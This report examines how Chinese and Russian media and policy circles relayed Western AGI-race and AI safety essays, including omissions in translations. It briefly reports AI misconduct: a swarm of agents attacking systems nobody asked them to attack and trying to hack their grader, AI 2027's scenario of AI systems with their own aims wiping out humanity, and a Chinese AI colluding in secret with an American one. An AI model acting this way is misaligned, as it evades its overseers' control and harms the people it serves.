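# How Chinese and Russian policy communities read Western writing on the AGI race and AI safety

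## What did Western authors write, and who reads it in China and Russia?

Artificial general intelligence (AGI) is AI able to do most intellectual work at least as well as people. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than the best humans at almost everything. Since 2024 several Western authors have published long essays predicting that one or both will arrive within a few years, and arguing that the United States and China are competing to build them first. They wrote mainly for American officials and engineers, but people in Beijing and Moscow read the essays too. Chinese technology journalists translated and summarised them for a large public, the Chinese foreign ministry answered a question about one of them, and Russian state media passed on a Chinese newspaper's attack on the same essay.

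A few terms recur in this writing. A timeline is a forecast of when AGI or superintelligence will arrive. Race framing means describing AI development as a contest between states that one side will win. One version, which The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* attributes mainly to American policymakers and think tanks, is that whoever first builds something resembling AGI wins, because the winner will use it for strategic gain. President Donald Trump expressed this view in September 2026 when he said "whoever wins AI, wins", according to an Associated Press report in ABC News' *Beijing hits back at Anthropic CEO’s call to curb China's AI development* (2026).

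Race framing rests on the idea of a decisive advantage, a lead so large that its holder could dominate all rivals permanently. Most technologies don't give any country such a lead, because others catch up with whoever gets there first. An author who argues that AI is a race with a finish line therefore has to explain why AI would be different.

### Five texts, 2024 to 2026

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made the fullest attempt at that explanation in *Situational Awareness*, a book-length series of essays from June 2024. He called AGI by 2027 "strikingly plausible" and expected superintelligence soon afterwards, once AI systems could do AI research themselves. He makes his case about China in the chapter *IIId. The Free World Must Prevail*, where he argues that billions of automated scientists would make a century of military progress in less than a decade. He compares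 the result to the Gulf War of 1991, when a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 31 tanks while Iraq lost at least 3,000. He thinks a lead of one to three years in superintelligence could give as large an advantage, and a few months might be enough if AI progress became explosive. Even a nuclear arsenal would not protect the loser, he argues, because better sensors could find its submarines and swarms of tiny drones could disable its missiles.

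In his mid-2024 essay, the best known on the AGI race, Aschenbrenner wrote that China could compete. Its factories could already make 7-nanometre chips, which he considered good enough, and in ten years it had built roughly as much new generating capacity as the entire United States possesses. He thought the West's lead in algorithms might soon be equivalent to having a computing cluster ten or even a hundred times larger, but he expected China to steal the algorithms from badly guarded American laboratories. He did not think China had properly entered the race yet, and wrote that its effort would begin "if and when the CCP [Chinese Communist Party] wakes up to AGI".

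He asked Washington to secure the AI laboratories, to keep a "healthy lead" together with its allies, and to use that lead to enforce safety rules on everyone else. He had in mind a state project on the scale of the Manhattan Project. He thought a safety treaty with China was fanciful, because any government that took AGI seriously enough to sign one would also see what it could gain by breaking out of it.

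*Superintelligence Strategy*, from March 2025, reads in part as a reply. Its authors are Dan Hendrycks, who directs the Center for AI Safety in San Francisco, Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, and Alexandr Wang, who then ran the data company Scale AI. They do not commit to a particular year. They expect China to reason about superintelligence much as the United States does, and so they expect an American Manhattan Project to fail. They argue that data centres of the necessary size are impossible to hide, and that a state that saw its rival close to superintelligence would spy on the project, then attack it with malware and, if that failed, bomb the data centres. Since each side can do this to the other, neither can safely race for dominance. They call this stand-off "mutual assured AI malfunction", after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction. They ask governments to prepare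 for this kind of deterrence, to keep advanced chips and dangerous models away from terrorists and rogue states, and to build more chips and drones at home.

A month later Daniel Kokotajlo, who had also left OpenAI, and four co-authors published *AI 2027*, a month-by-month story backed by forecasts. A fictional American company automates its own research, which leads to recursive self-improvement, meaning AI does the research that produces better AI. Chinese agents steal one of the company's models, the Chinese government combines its own companies into a single national effort, and superintelligence exists before the end of 2027. *AI 2027* has two endings. In one, both governments keep going because each fears the other, and the AI systems, which have acquired aims of their own, wipe out humanity. In the other, the Americans slow down long enough to rebuild their AI in a form they can supervise,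 and they still come out ahead. Kokotajlo and his colleagues presented the story as a prediction and did not recommend policies to governments, though the first ending is clearly a warning.

The last two texts come from Dario Amodei, the chief executive of Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. His position gives them a weight that the others lack, but it also gives him an obvious commercial interest. On 26 January 2026 he published *The Adolescence of Technology*, a 20,000-word essay. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic CEO Dario Amodei’s 20,000-word essay on how AI ‘will test’ humanity*, recommended it more for its remedies than for its warnings. The essay asks readers to imagine 50 million people, each more capable than any Nobel laureate, appearing somewhere in the world in about 2027. Amodei wrote that AI matching this description could be one or two years away, though it might also take considerably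 longer. A second passage, which appears in Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026), also makes a qualified forecast that if the trend of the past decade continues, "which is not certain", AI will be better than humans at essentially everything within a few years. Journalists tend to repeat such forecasts without the qualifications.

The dangers Amodei listed in January included AI that seizes power, dictatorships that use AI for repression, and individuals who use it to make biological weapons. He described the CCP as having a clear path to an "AI-enabled totalitarian nightmare". Semafor's *Anthropic CEO Amodei warns of AI’s fast-coming changes* summarized his remedies as controls on chip exports to China, research into safe AI, and laws that require AI companies to be open about their systems. He did not ask for a slowdown. He argued that if companies in democracies stopped, authoritarian countries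 would carry on, and he saw no way to persuade them to stop.

By 12 September he had partly changed his mind. Amodei (2026), in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, gives two reasons. Recursive self-improvement had begun in earnest across the industry that summer. And in what he calls the OpenAI-Hugging Face incident, a swarm of AI agents had attacked computer systems that nobody had asked them to attack, and had tried to hack the program that graded their work. Within six to twelve months, he feared, a more capable swarm could take over the entire internet. His plan has three steps:

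- Every leading AI company lets outside evaluators work inside it with the access of an employee, as some bank supervisors do. Anthropic committed itself to this at once.
- Companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and on limits to the rate of progress, with help from governments where the law stands in the way.
- The United States and other democracies try to reach an understanding with authoritarian governments, and take the difficulty of checking compliance seriously.

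Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk later endorsed the essay, according to The Straits Times' *China’s Global Times blasts Anthropic’s calls to slow AI* (2026).

In the same essay, Amodei called for several measures against China. Stan (2026), in *Beijing calls Amodei’s AI slowdown plan a Cold War script*, lists a refusal to sell powerful chips or chipmaking equipment, and crackdowns on smuggling and on Chinese companies' remote use of data centres abroad. Amodei also wanted action against distillation, which means training a model on the outputs of a stronger one. He wrote that a Chinese lead "would pose grave danger for the United States and the world", because Chinese projects would run the risks that American companies were avoiding and, if they avoided disaster, could dominate democracies militarily.

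Amodei combines these requests with a plea for caution because he thinks a longer lead gives democracies more time for safety work. *The Race to What?* (Bauschard, 2026) explains his view that democracies can slow down only by the size of their lead, since slowing any further would let Chinese projects overtake them. Amodei expected his measures to widen the American lead "significantly over the next 3-5 years". *Anthropic CEO's China-targeted AI curbs driven by commercial interests* (Global Times, 2026) highlighted that sentence, which contributed greatly to the essay's hostile reception in Beijing. He has kept this position. *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), published in November, restates the third step as coordination with China on safety "while also holding the line on export controls", and he still considers a full stop to AI development both infeasible and undesirable.

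### Three messages in one envelope

The five texts contain three messages: AGI is near, the other side must not get it first, and it may escape human control. These messages usually appear together, but a reader can accept some without the others. Someone can believe that AGI is near and dangerous, yet see it as a common problem rather than a contest between countries. In April 2026, for example, the US senator Bernie Sanders held a panel on AI as a threat to human survival, with the Chinese academics Xue Lan and Yi Zeng among the speakers, and proposed a treaty modelled on Cold War nuclear agreements. Someone else could want chip controls for ordinary military reasons while regarding AGI as science fiction.

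Concern about rivalry between countries is in tension with concern about loss of control, a situation in which people can no longer correct or stop an AI system. If nobody can control a superintelligence, the country that builds it first has won nothing. Bauschard, who writes a newsletter on education and AI, criticizes Amodei on this point because Amodei warns that AI may escape human control when he discusses safety, but treats it as an obedient instrument of the state that owns it when he discusses China.

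Aschenbrenner and Amodei both answer that a lead gives a country time. A country two months ahead has to rush, while one two years ahead can stop for six months at the dangerous moment to make sure its systems are sound. The reasoning is coherent, but it depends on the leader using the lead for safety when the moment comes, and a rival cannot check that in advance. From Beijing's perspective, they are asking China to accept a larger gap now in exchange for American prudence later. Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang do not ask for this kind of trust, because in their scheme each side is restrained by the other's ability to wreck its project.

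A Chinese or Russian reader can accept any one of these messages and reject the rest. Reporting that Western AI safety writing was received well or badly in China therefore means little without specifying the message.

### Readers in China, by how far they speak for the leadership

Individual people in China, rather than the country as a whole, read this writing, and they discuss it in outlets of very different standing. The order below runs from the most authoritative outlet to the least.

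1. **Ministry statements and *Qiushi*.** A spokesperson for the foreign or commerce ministry speaks for the government. *Qiushi* ("Seeking Truth") is the journal of the Party's Central Committee and regularly prints speeches by Xi Jinping, so an article there shows Party members which line to follow.
2. **Xinhua.** The state news agency answers directly to the central government, and newspapers across the country reprint its wording on sensitive subjects. Its signed commentaries carry less weight than its official announcements, but more than anything a newspaper publishes on its own account.
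3. **Global Times.** This nationalist tabloid belongs to the group that publishes *People's Daily*, the Party's main newspaper. Its editors work within the official line and have considerable freedom to be rude. On the September essay they wrote of a "Cold War playbook", where the foreign ministry's spokesperson, a day later, warned in general terms against fearmongering and vicious competition.
4. **Think tanks and universities.** Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance is the example that comes up most often. Scholars of this kind advise officials and attend international meetings, but they speak for themselves.
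5. **Commercial technology media.** The leading names are AI Era (新智元) and Synced (机器之心). Both publish on WeChat, the messaging app on which many Chinese people also read their news, and each has millions of followers. Below them come financial sites and the discussion threads of Zhihu, a question-and-answer website.

Some cases are hard to place in the order. In its report on Amodei's essay, *Global Times* quoted Xiao Qian, a vice dean of the Tsinghua institute, on Anthropic's commercial motives. The opinion came from a scholar, but a state newspaper's editors chose to print it with the views of two other critics and no defender, so the report is poor evidence of what Chinese scholars in general believe. *The Paper*, a digital newspaper in Shanghai, is also state media, although much of its reporting resembles that of a commercial outlet.

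In China, the most widely read coverage of Western essays on AI tends to come from outlets with the least official authority. *Chinese Audiences Are Reading Western AI Safety Discourse* (AI Frontiers, 2026) collected mainland coverage of the four texts that had appeared by January 2026 and found nearly all of it in commercial outlets. The only official sources were *The Paper* and one state-backed think tank. At least hundreds of thousands of people read about each essay in this coverage, but it didn't tell them what the leadership thought. The September essay was the exception, because *Global Times* and the ministries responded within two days. Comparing the friendly Chinese articles of January with the angry ones of September therefore means comparing different parts of the Chinese press as well as different essays.

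### How an idea climbs from a journalist to a regulator

The lower layers matter for policy because ideas move up from them. Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, has traced how China came to write its first AI regulations, and he describes the process as a funnel. First, a real-world problem attracts attention. Party ideology and Xi's priorities limit which responses are acceptable. Within those limits, academics, journalists and researchers at technology companies argue about what the problem is and what to call it, borrowing freely from foreign debates. Officials draw on these ideas when they draft rules, and the ministries bargain over the text.

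China's rules on deepfakes are an example of the funnel. Both the word "deepfake" and the worry about the technology came from the United States. Researchers at Tencent, which owns WeChat and had a commercial interest in the technology, promoted a more neutral name, "deep synthesis", which left room for legitimate uses. The regulation that came into force in January 2023 took up the American worry but used "deep synthesis" in its title.

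AI Frontiers' contributor extends Sheehan's account to the AGI essays, and suggests that writers for AI Era and Synced may influence both policymakers and the staff of Chinese AI companies. This is plausible but unproven. Sheehan's cases concern products that people already had on their phones and that were causing complaints, whereas AGI is still a forecast. Decisions about AGI also involve military planning and relations with Washington, where fewer people have a say and almost none of the debate is public. Sheehan shows that a WeChat article can lead to a regulation. To show that the AGI essays have had this kind of influence, one would need to find their ideas or phrases in official documents.

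### One word for safety and security

Language complicates that search. In English, "AI safety" is mostly about harm from the system itself, through accident or loss of control, while "AI security" is mostly about protecting systems and countries from hostile people. Chinese has one everyday word for both, *anquan* (安全), which appears on factory signs about hard hats and in the term for "national security". Chinese specialists can add a qualifier to be more precise, but officials often leave it out, and the translator then has to choose between "safety" and "security".

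Two English reports of the same *Global Times* editorial used different words for what was probably the same Chinese term, *anquan*, which can mean either "safety" or "security". According to the Associated Press, the editorial conceded that Amodei's essay appeared on the surface to concern "global AI security". In The Straits Times, the concession was that it looked like a rational statement about "safety risks". The choice of word matters more in an article by the head of the Ministry of State Security, China's main intelligence service. In the Associated Press's translation, he called for a faster build-up of a system to prevent and manage "AI security risks". That sounds like an intelligence chief's concern, whereas "AI safety risks" would make him sound like a participant in the Western debate about uncontrollable machines. He may well have meant both, since the Party's concept of national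 security includes political stability, dependence on foreign chips and dangerous technology.

A Chinese official who promises to strengthen AI *anquan* could mean censoring chatbots, protecting against hackers, building a domestic chip industry or preventing a machine that nobody can switch off. The phrase "AI safety" in an English translation doesn't show which of these he meant, but his examples usually make it clear.

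### Readers in Russia

There is far less evidence about Russian readers than about Chinese readers, and it comes mostly from foreign-policy institutions, with much less from technologists.

The Russian International Affairs Council (RIAC) is a think tank that the Russian state set up in 2010, with the foreign ministry among its founders. The Valdai Club, founded in 2004, brings Russian and foreign experts together every autumn, and Vladimir Putin usually addresses the meeting. PIR Center, a non-governmental institute in Moscow, has worked on nuclear weapons and arms control since 1994, so its staff approach AI with a background in treaties and verification. *Russia in Global Affairs* is the country's best-known foreign-policy journal, and its editor, Fyodor Lukyanov, is also research director of the Valdai Club. All four are closer to diplomacy than to laboratory research. The circle is small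 and its members write for one another's publications, which makes a ranking like the Chinese one hard to draw up.

Sputnik is a Russian state news service that publishes for audiences outside Russia. Its output is evidence of what Moscow wants foreigners to read, but weak evidence of what Russian experts think. On 17 September 2026 it published *Anthropic CEO’s China AI Curbs Draw Criticism as ‘Hostile’ and ‘Groundless’* (2026). The headline and opening summary closely follow those of the *Global Times* report from three days earlier.

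## How have Chinese media relayed the Western essays?

Most people in China who know the Western essays know them from a Chinese summary or translation, so they depend on what journalists and bloggers chose to pass on. Two studies have examined those choices, one covering 61 articles and posts about four essays and the other covering nine items about *AI 2027*, mostly from the first days after its publication. Both found that the coverage showed lively interest in the essays' predictions about AI but tended to leave out their passages about China.

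### Sixty-one articles on four essays

Calvin Duff, a British diplomat on sabbatical whose last posting was in Hong Kong, did the larger study during a fellowship at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research institute. AI Frontiers published it in May 2026. Duff collected mainland Chinese coverage of *Situational Awareness*, *Superintelligence Strategy*, *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*. Most items had between 1,000 and 100,000 views, and only six had more. He estimates the total readership at over a million for *AI 2027* and *The Adolescence of Technology*, and in the hundreds of thousands for the other two. Those numbers are large for long, technical foreign essays, but small for a country with more than a billion internet users. A view may also mean only that someone opened the article.

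Coverage grew over time, and Duff suggests that DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose model surprised the world in early 2025, may have contributed. The article counts don't fit that explanation well. *Superintelligence Strategy* came out in March 2025, soon after DeepSeek's success, but drew only six articles, while *Situational Awareness* drew 13. The subject of *Superintelligence Strategy* probably limited its coverage because, as Duff notes, deterrence between states is a more sensitive topic than powerful machines and less interesting to people who follow technology news. *Situational Awareness* also received renewed coverage about a year after publication because of the returns of Aschenbrenner's hedge fund. Some of those later readers were presumably more interested in his investments than in his views on superintelligence.

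Duff classed 85% of the sources, about 52 of the 61, as neutral, meaning they took no position on what the essay said. He also describes the general pattern as "serious, sympathetic engagement", which is a stronger claim. A journalist who summarises a forecast without comment may believe it, doubt it, or simply not have had time to comment. Some of the responses were certainly sympathetic. AI Era covered Amodei's January essay a day after it appeared, told its readers that the new power hung over humanity like the sword of Damocles, and called Amodei "gentle and elegant". A Zhihu user compared humanity to passengers discussing dinner in the back of a car whose front has already gone over a cliff. But two or three sympathetic examples can't show what people thought when they wrote some fifty neutral articles.

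The figure is better evidence that officials had not given the press a line on these essays. If they had, one would expect far more than nine or so sources to take a position. Duff concludes that China had no coherent, state-led account of advanced AI at the time, which seems right for the first months of 2026.

Duff's second main finding is that only 43% of the Chinese sources mentioned competition between the United States and China, nearly always in passing, though it is a central theme of all four essays. He gives the share as 60% for *AI 2027* and 18% for *The Adolescence of Technology*. These two percentages are based on very few articles. If each source dealt with one essay, these two essays account for 42 of the 61 sources, or about 21 each, which gives the following rough numbers.

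| Essay | Articles | Articles that mention US-China competition |
|---|---|---|
| *AI 2027* | about 21 | 12 or 13 (60%) |
| *The Adolescence of Technology* | about 21 | 4 (18%) |
| *Situational Awareness* and *Superintelligence Strategy* | 19 | about 10 (roughly half) |
| All four | 61 | 26 (43%) |

Amodei's *The Adolescence of Technology* pulls the average down. Without the articles on it, more than half of the rest (about 22 of 40) mention the competition. The essay's own share is 18%, though three more articles mentioning the competition would have raised it to a third. The gap between it and *AI 2027* is still large enough to need explaining, and the structure of the two texts explains part of it. China has a role in the plot of *AI 2027*, whereas Amodei's essay discusses it in one item of a list and some remarks about chips. Those passages attack the Communist Party by name, and a writer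 with limited space can also leave them out without distorting the summary.

Some writers softened the essays. A technology account called 硅星GenAI kept Amodei's warning that someone might use AI to seize power, but did not say he had the Chinese government in mind. A headhunting firm translated "CCP" as "large state entities".

### What a "full translation" left out

Wallstreetcn (华尔街见闻), a prominent financial news service, published a full-length translation of Amodei's essay three days after it appeared. According to Duff, the translation omitted only the paragraph on the CCP. This omission is more significant than a gap in a short summary, which would leave out most of the essay anyway.

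The table shows what else is missing by comparing one chapter of Amodei's original, on the use of AI to seize power, with Wallstreetcn's *Human civilization faces the most severe test!* (2026). The Wallstreetcn text is an English version from a broker's website, so small differences in wording may come from translation into Chinese and back.

| Amodei's original | Wallstreetcn's version |
|---|---|
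| Lists four tools of dictatorship: autonomous weapons, surveillance, propaganda and strategic advice | Has no item on surveillance |
| Mentions the worry that TikTok spreads CCP propaganda to children | Leaves this out |
| Ranks the actors he fears: the CCP, democracies, other undemocratic countries with large data centres, AI companies | Starts with democracies |
| Says nobody should sell chips, chipmaking tools or data centres to the CCP | Calls chips a bottleneck and blocking them effective, without naming the CCP |
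| Says China is several years behind in making advanced chips | Keeps this |
| Says democracies should defend Taiwan and weaken autocracies from within | Keeps this |

The cuts left inconsistencies in Wallstreetcn's version. The item on strategic advice still refers to three tools listed before it, although only two remain, and a later paragraph discusses the deleted surveillance item as though the reader had just seen it. The change to the ranking is more misleading. Amodei lists the actors "in order of severity", so a reader of this version would conclude that the head of Anthropic considers democratic governments the worst danger.

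Politics doesn't explain every omission. A reference to the Fourth Amendment of the US constitution is also missing, which looks like ordinary shortening. But the sentences about the CCP are missing from different parts of the chapter, while the sentences around them remain.

The passages Wallstreetcn kept are perhaps more surprising than the ones it cut. They include Amodei's arguments that democracies should use their intelligence services to undermine authoritarian governments, that armed drones might be crucial to defending Taiwan, and that dictatorship may become a form of government nobody can accept. Whoever made the cuts seems to have removed mentions of the Party and of surveillance but left in general hostility to dictatorship. Chinese readers could still guess that Amodei meant China. Wallstreetcn also kept the call for chip controls, although its introduction presents them as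 a way to curb the misuse of AI and doesn't mention China as the target.

### The first days of *AI 2027*

The smaller study, *Early Chinese Language Media Coverage of the AI 2027 Report*, is a year older and examines each item more closely. This post on the online forum LessWrong covers one news article, one discussion thread, two videos and five blog posts, most of them published from 4 to 7 April 2025, within days of the scenario's release.

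AI Era wrote the news article. It came out on WeChat less than a day after *AI 2027* did, and then on the financial site Sina Finance and in *The Paper*. The headline promised a "doomsday timeline" in which humans become NPCs, the background characters of a video game. The article then gave the timeline:

- Late 2025: a company builds the most expensive AI in the world.
- Early 2026: AI automates programming.
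- Late 2026: AI replaces some jobs.
- March 2027: an algorithmic breakthrough produces a model called Agent-2.
- June 2027: AI learns to improve itself and catches up with human researchers.
- July 2027: AGI arrives.
- September 2027: Agent-4 overtakes the human researchers.
- December 2027: Agent-5 is consolidating its power, and people have a few months left in which to control their future.

AI Era's account leaves out China entirely, including its awakening to AGI in mid-2026 and its theft of an American model. The omission changes the argument, because the two governments' fear of each other makes the disaster hard to avoid. AI Era's readers received the two messages about AI itself but not the one about rivals.

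The article ended with American critics who found the scenario unscientific or unrealistic, and it described some opinions of the people behind the scenario as extreme. A summary like this takes no position of its own, but it may still leave readers unconvinced by the scenario.

Five of the nine items mentioned the race between the two countries, close to the 60% Duff found a year later, but most of the five had tiny audiences. One was a video with 105 views, and another was a blog post with 24. A post on Weibo, a service like Twitter, mentioned the race briefly. The blogger Liu Wei covered it in much more detail, describing the theft of the American model, China's failure to catch up, and a Chinese AI that betrays its makers in secret talks with an American one. He lightly disguised China as "East Big" (东大). He may well live abroad, since he published on WordPress, which is difficult to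 use inside China.

The fifth was a thread on Zhihu, which had about 155,000 views and at least 36 answers within two weeks. Its contributors discussed the original English text with all its passages on China. Many resented the text, complaining that it was biased against China and cast the country as the villain. One asked why former OpenAI employees hated China when, by his count, 28% of OpenAI's staff were Chinese immigrants. A few wanted Beijing to be tougher on Washington or to take Taiwan. Others discussed the scenario's substance. Hu Yiming placed it in what he called an "AGI Manhattan Consensus" among people around OpenAI, and questioned its assumptions about how hard it is to make AI safe. Another user took the forecast seriously because Kokotajlo's earlier predictions had come true.

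The calm tone of much Chinese coverage seems to depend partly on the cuts. A commenter on the LessWrong post wrote that the passages about stolen models sound to Chinese people like one more claim that China is bad, and that many stop reading before they reach the main argument. Removing such passages may therefore get the warning about AI a fairer hearing, but readers never learn how central the contest with China is to the people giving the warning.

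The LessWrong post also found that audiences were small "across the board", while Duff estimated over a million readers. The figures differ mostly because the post looked at the first few days and Duff's estimate covers everything up to early 2026. The post had no readership figures for Sina Finance or *The Paper* either, the largest outlets in its sample.

Several of the nine items say *AI 2027* has 76 pages, when it has 71, and they tend to pick the same milestones, so their writers were probably copying from one another. If the same happened among Duff's 61 sources, a single writer's decision to leave out China could appear in the figures several times.

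### Science fiction and mockery

Some Chinese writers did not take *AI 2027* seriously. Two contributors to the Zhihu thread called it "semi-science fiction" and suspected that it was really meant to influence American policy. Liu Pangpang, who writes on the news site of the technology company Tencent, called it scaremongering, though worth reading. He kept the line in which China awakens to AGI in mid-2026 and asked, adding a smiling face, whether the country hadn't woken up ahead of schedule.

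The "science fiction" label could also protect a writer. A post on Juejin, a site for programmers, was titled "AI 2027: A Science Fiction Article", and it was the most faithful summary in the sample. It covered the race, the theft of the American model and even Taiwan. The LessWrong post suggests that the label let the writer discuss these topics. So when a Chinese article calls a Western forecast science fiction, the writer may be judging the forecast or taking a precaution. A Weibo account linked to Peking University instead insisted that *AI 2027* was a serious projection.

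The most elaborate mockery targeted a different text, a scenario set in June 2028 that the American firm Citrini Research published on 22 February 2026. In the scenario, AI destroys office jobs, consumers stop spending, and software and payment companies collapse. Technology and financial shares fell sharply after it was published. On 24 February Bob Chen, a venture capitalist and former economist at the Chinese Academy of Social Sciences, posted a Chinese edition on his WeChat blog. In the English translation, *The 2028 Chinese Intelligence Crisis* (Chen, 2026), American unemployment reaches 10.2% and China is barely affected.

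China escapes because it is inefficient. Officials meet in antique conference rooms where someone tops up the tea every ten minutes and nobody takes a record, so AI has nothing to read. Their decisions come out as a few lines on a sheet of A4 paper. Subscription software never caught on, so AI can't replace it. The big internet platforms refuse to share data with one another, and they keep their AI assistants going by offering users subsidised milk tea. Meanwhile, China sells so much cheap AI abroad that Washington accuses it of supplying "intellectual weapons" to wreck the American economy.

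Citrini's scenario is about jobs and markets, not a race to AGI or loss of control, so Chen's parody can't show what Chinese readers think of Aschenbrenner or Amodei. But Chen raises an objection that also applies to their forecasts. Chen accepts that AI will be very capable but doubts that it will quickly transform a country whose institutions keep it out. Much of the parody makes fun of those institutions.

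### Who makes the cuts?

A writer, an editor or a censor could have removed the passages on China. Both studies attribute most of the removals to writers and editors, and there are good reasons to agree. Anyone in mainland China could open the original essays, and some outlets discussed China's role openly. The changes also vary widely, from a headhunter's euphemism to a trimmed timeline to a translation with missing passages, and a common order from above would probably have made them more uniform.

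The route of AI Era's article supports this. It appeared first on a commercial WeChat account and last in *The Paper*, so the state-owned newspaper may have just reprinted something that was already safe to print. The LessWrong post calls it notable that mainstream outlets carried a timeline without China, but warns against reading too much into one case.

Self-censorship is an effect of state censorship, even when officials have no opinion on the essay in question. A blogger who could lose his account, or worse, doesn't need instructions to cut passages, and because the rules are vague, he may cut more than any official would have asked for.

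Duff adds a second motive, that readers of technology news care more about new machines than about geopolitics. That could explain most of the short summaries, but not Wallstreetcn's version, because an outlet that translates nearly 20,000 words has no reason to save space on the actor its Chinese readers know best. A case cited in the LessWrong post may not have a political motive. Someone put 46 minutes of a three-hour podcast interview with Kokotajlo on the video site Bilibili with Chinese subtitles. The missing part includes a chapter on the race with China, and the post suggests that leaving it out may have been an editorial choice. But the video consists of the first four chapters in order, so the uploader may just have stopped there.

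Both studies also miss any articles that censors deleted before the researchers searched. This matters more for Duff, who searched in 2026 for coverage dating back to 2024. Readers can partly check for deletions by seeing which links to the nine items from April 2025 still work.

### Censorship as a signal

The authors of the LessWrong post had a larger aim. They wanted to know whether Beijing had woken up to AGI, as it does in *AI 2027*, and they proposed to use censorship as an indicator. If the leadership came to see AGI as a matter of national security, they reasoned, three things should follow:

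1. Censors would block foreign AGI forecasts more consistently, especially those about a contest with China.
2. The state would control domestic discussion of AI more tightly, and acceptable opinions would become more uniform.
3. Officials would put out approved messages about China's AI capabilities and ambitions.

If forecasts continued to circulate freely, on the other hand, AGI had perhaps not yet become a security priority.

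Of the three signs, the predicted blocking has the least evidence. In May 2026, about a year after the proposal, all four essays in Duff's study still appeared to be accessible in mainland China. One commenter under the LessWrong post had pointed out that China's firewall uses a blacklist, that popular new sites can take months to be added, and that *AI 2027* might be too obscure ever to be added. A delay of months is unlikely to explain why it was still accessible after more than a year, but its obscurity could.

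Evidence of tighter control is mixed. The New York Times' *Where Are China’s A.I. Doomers?* reports that posts about self-driving car crashes disappeared after attracting wide attention, and that state media likened worries about taxi drivers' jobs to those of the Luddites, the English workers who smashed machines. These subjects affect people's safety and wages now. The LessWrong post argues that Chinese censors care most about material that could bring people together to act, which a forecast about 2027 doesn't do. The removals therefore suggest concern about public order and the government's plans for AI in the economy, but they are little evidence of attitudes toward AGI. Opinion became more uniform in September 2026, when Global Times counted 12 mentions of China in Amodei's new essay and the foreign ministry also objected, as the Associated Press's *China bristles at Anthropic CEO’s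 ‘fearmongering’ about its AI development* (2026) reported. A state newspaper was now emphasizing what Wallstreetcn had removed in January. But it was responding to a proposal to hold China back, and its hostility doesn't show whether anyone in Beijing believes that AGI is near.

Approved messages about AI have appeared. In July 2026 Xi Jinping gave the keynote speech at the World AI Conference in Shanghai and presented a new international AI organisation, WAICO, with 29 founding signatories. According to Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026*, he again emphasised open source and AI as a public good. But a government would say this whether or not it expected superintelligence. The Chinese government had already announced an economic programme in August 2025 under which AI should penetrate more than 70% of Chinese society by 2027 and 90% by 2030.

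One of the three signs is missing, one is ambiguous, and the third is present but would probably have appeared anyway. An indicator is useful only if it varies with the thing it indicates, and free circulation fails that test too. Another commenter suggested that clever censors might allow *AI 2027* because it predicts a catastrophe for everyone, including China, and a third noted that the leadership could be paying close attention but keeping its discussions off the public internet.

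The state's treatment of Chinese models may be more informative than its treatment of foreign essays. Press reports say that Beijing is considering limits on foreign access to its most advanced models, although the heads of Chinese laboratories told Asia Society's researchers that the government had not pressed them to close anything. Even such limits would be hard to interpret. A contributor to DigiChina's *Forum*, a collection of expert comments on Xi's speech, writes that the idea could come from genuine worry about uncontrollable AI or from fear of leaking know-how.

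### Technology readers and policy readers

Based on his findings, Duff thinks Western authors influence Chinese discussion more than they realise, and that wide knowledge of the risks makes Chinese developers less likely to build advanced AI without being aware of them. This is most convincing for engineers, who plausibly read AI Era and Synced as part of their work. Duff claims only a basic awareness of the risks, which doesn't make Chinese systems safe.

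The case is weaker for policymakers, because the people in his sample read for other reasons. Wallstreetcn introduced Amodei's essay to investors with his forecasts for economic growth, office jobs and trillion-dollar fortunes. Hobbyists often use the word "AGI" more loosely than the essays do. ChinaTalk's *Inside China's Giant AGI Wiki*, a study of a large online guide maintained by Chinese AI enthusiasts, argues that for them the term stands for the glamour of Western technology and the hope of quick money. China has an AGI-themed bar, and big technology companies and investors sent flowers when it opened. Seven of the 26 people on the enthusiasts' list of the most important people in AI are from China, and most of those seven are company heads.

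People who work on policy seem to choose different texts from the technology press and to notice different things in them. *Superintelligence Strategy* received the least press coverage of the four essays, but it was the one that a state-backed think tank discussed. In June 2026 Amodei published another essay, asking democracies to share chips among themselves and deny them to adversaries, and an AI governance research centre in Shanghai published an analysis within four days. Most of the technology press left out geopolitics, but Fudan University's *Restricted Anthropic Frontier Models and Its AI Governance Framework* (2026) opens by listing the geopolitical order among Amodei's subjects, then turns immediately to an American government measure of 12 June that made Anthropic cut off foreign users of its two newest models.

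## Do Chinese policymakers believe they are in a race to AGI?

China's leaders openly compete with the United States in AI. But the public evidence up to late 2026 doesn't show that they expect AGI within a few years, or that they are organising the country to reach it first. The heads of several Chinese AI companies, however, call AGI their goal, and during 2026 some of them began to describe their work as recursive self-improvement.

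Someone who says that China is in an AI race may be making any of these claims:

- China competes in AI. It wants better models, better chips and more customers than the United States has, much as it does in electric cars.
- China is racing to AGI. Its leaders expect AGI soon, and they are spending money and concentrating chips so as to have it before the Americans.
- China seeks a decisive advantage. Its leaders want AGI or superintelligence first because they think it would give them one.

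A government can compete in AI for decades without expecting AGI, or want AGI early for economic growth without seeking permanent dominance. American officials rarely distinguish between these positions. Brookings' *The Beijing Brief* (2026), a podcast episode from June, includes clips of two cabinet members. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent says that America leads and wants to keep its lead, which describes ordinary competition. Interior Secretary Doug Burgum says that America "cannot lose to China in the AI arms race", which implies that the race has an end.

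### The dispute in early 2025

In early 2025, ChinaTalk's *An anon asks the question* presented the dispute as a dialogue between a Believer, who thinks China is racing to beat America to AGI, and a Skeptic. They argue over who in China is "AGI-pilled", slang for convinced that AI will surpass people at essentially all mental work within years rather than decades.

The Believer's best official evidence dates from spring 2023, when the Politburo, the Party's top leadership body, called for the development of *tongyong rengong zhineng* (通用人工智能). This is the usual Chinese translation of "artificial general intelligence", but it can also mean "general-purpose AI", a system that does many tasks instead of one. The Skeptic points out that *People's Daily* explained the phrase in the second sense a couple of months later. The industry ministry then included it in a funding round alongside humanoid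 robots and the metaverse. The projects aimed for data centres with 1,024 AI chips, while American companies were building clusters of 100,000.

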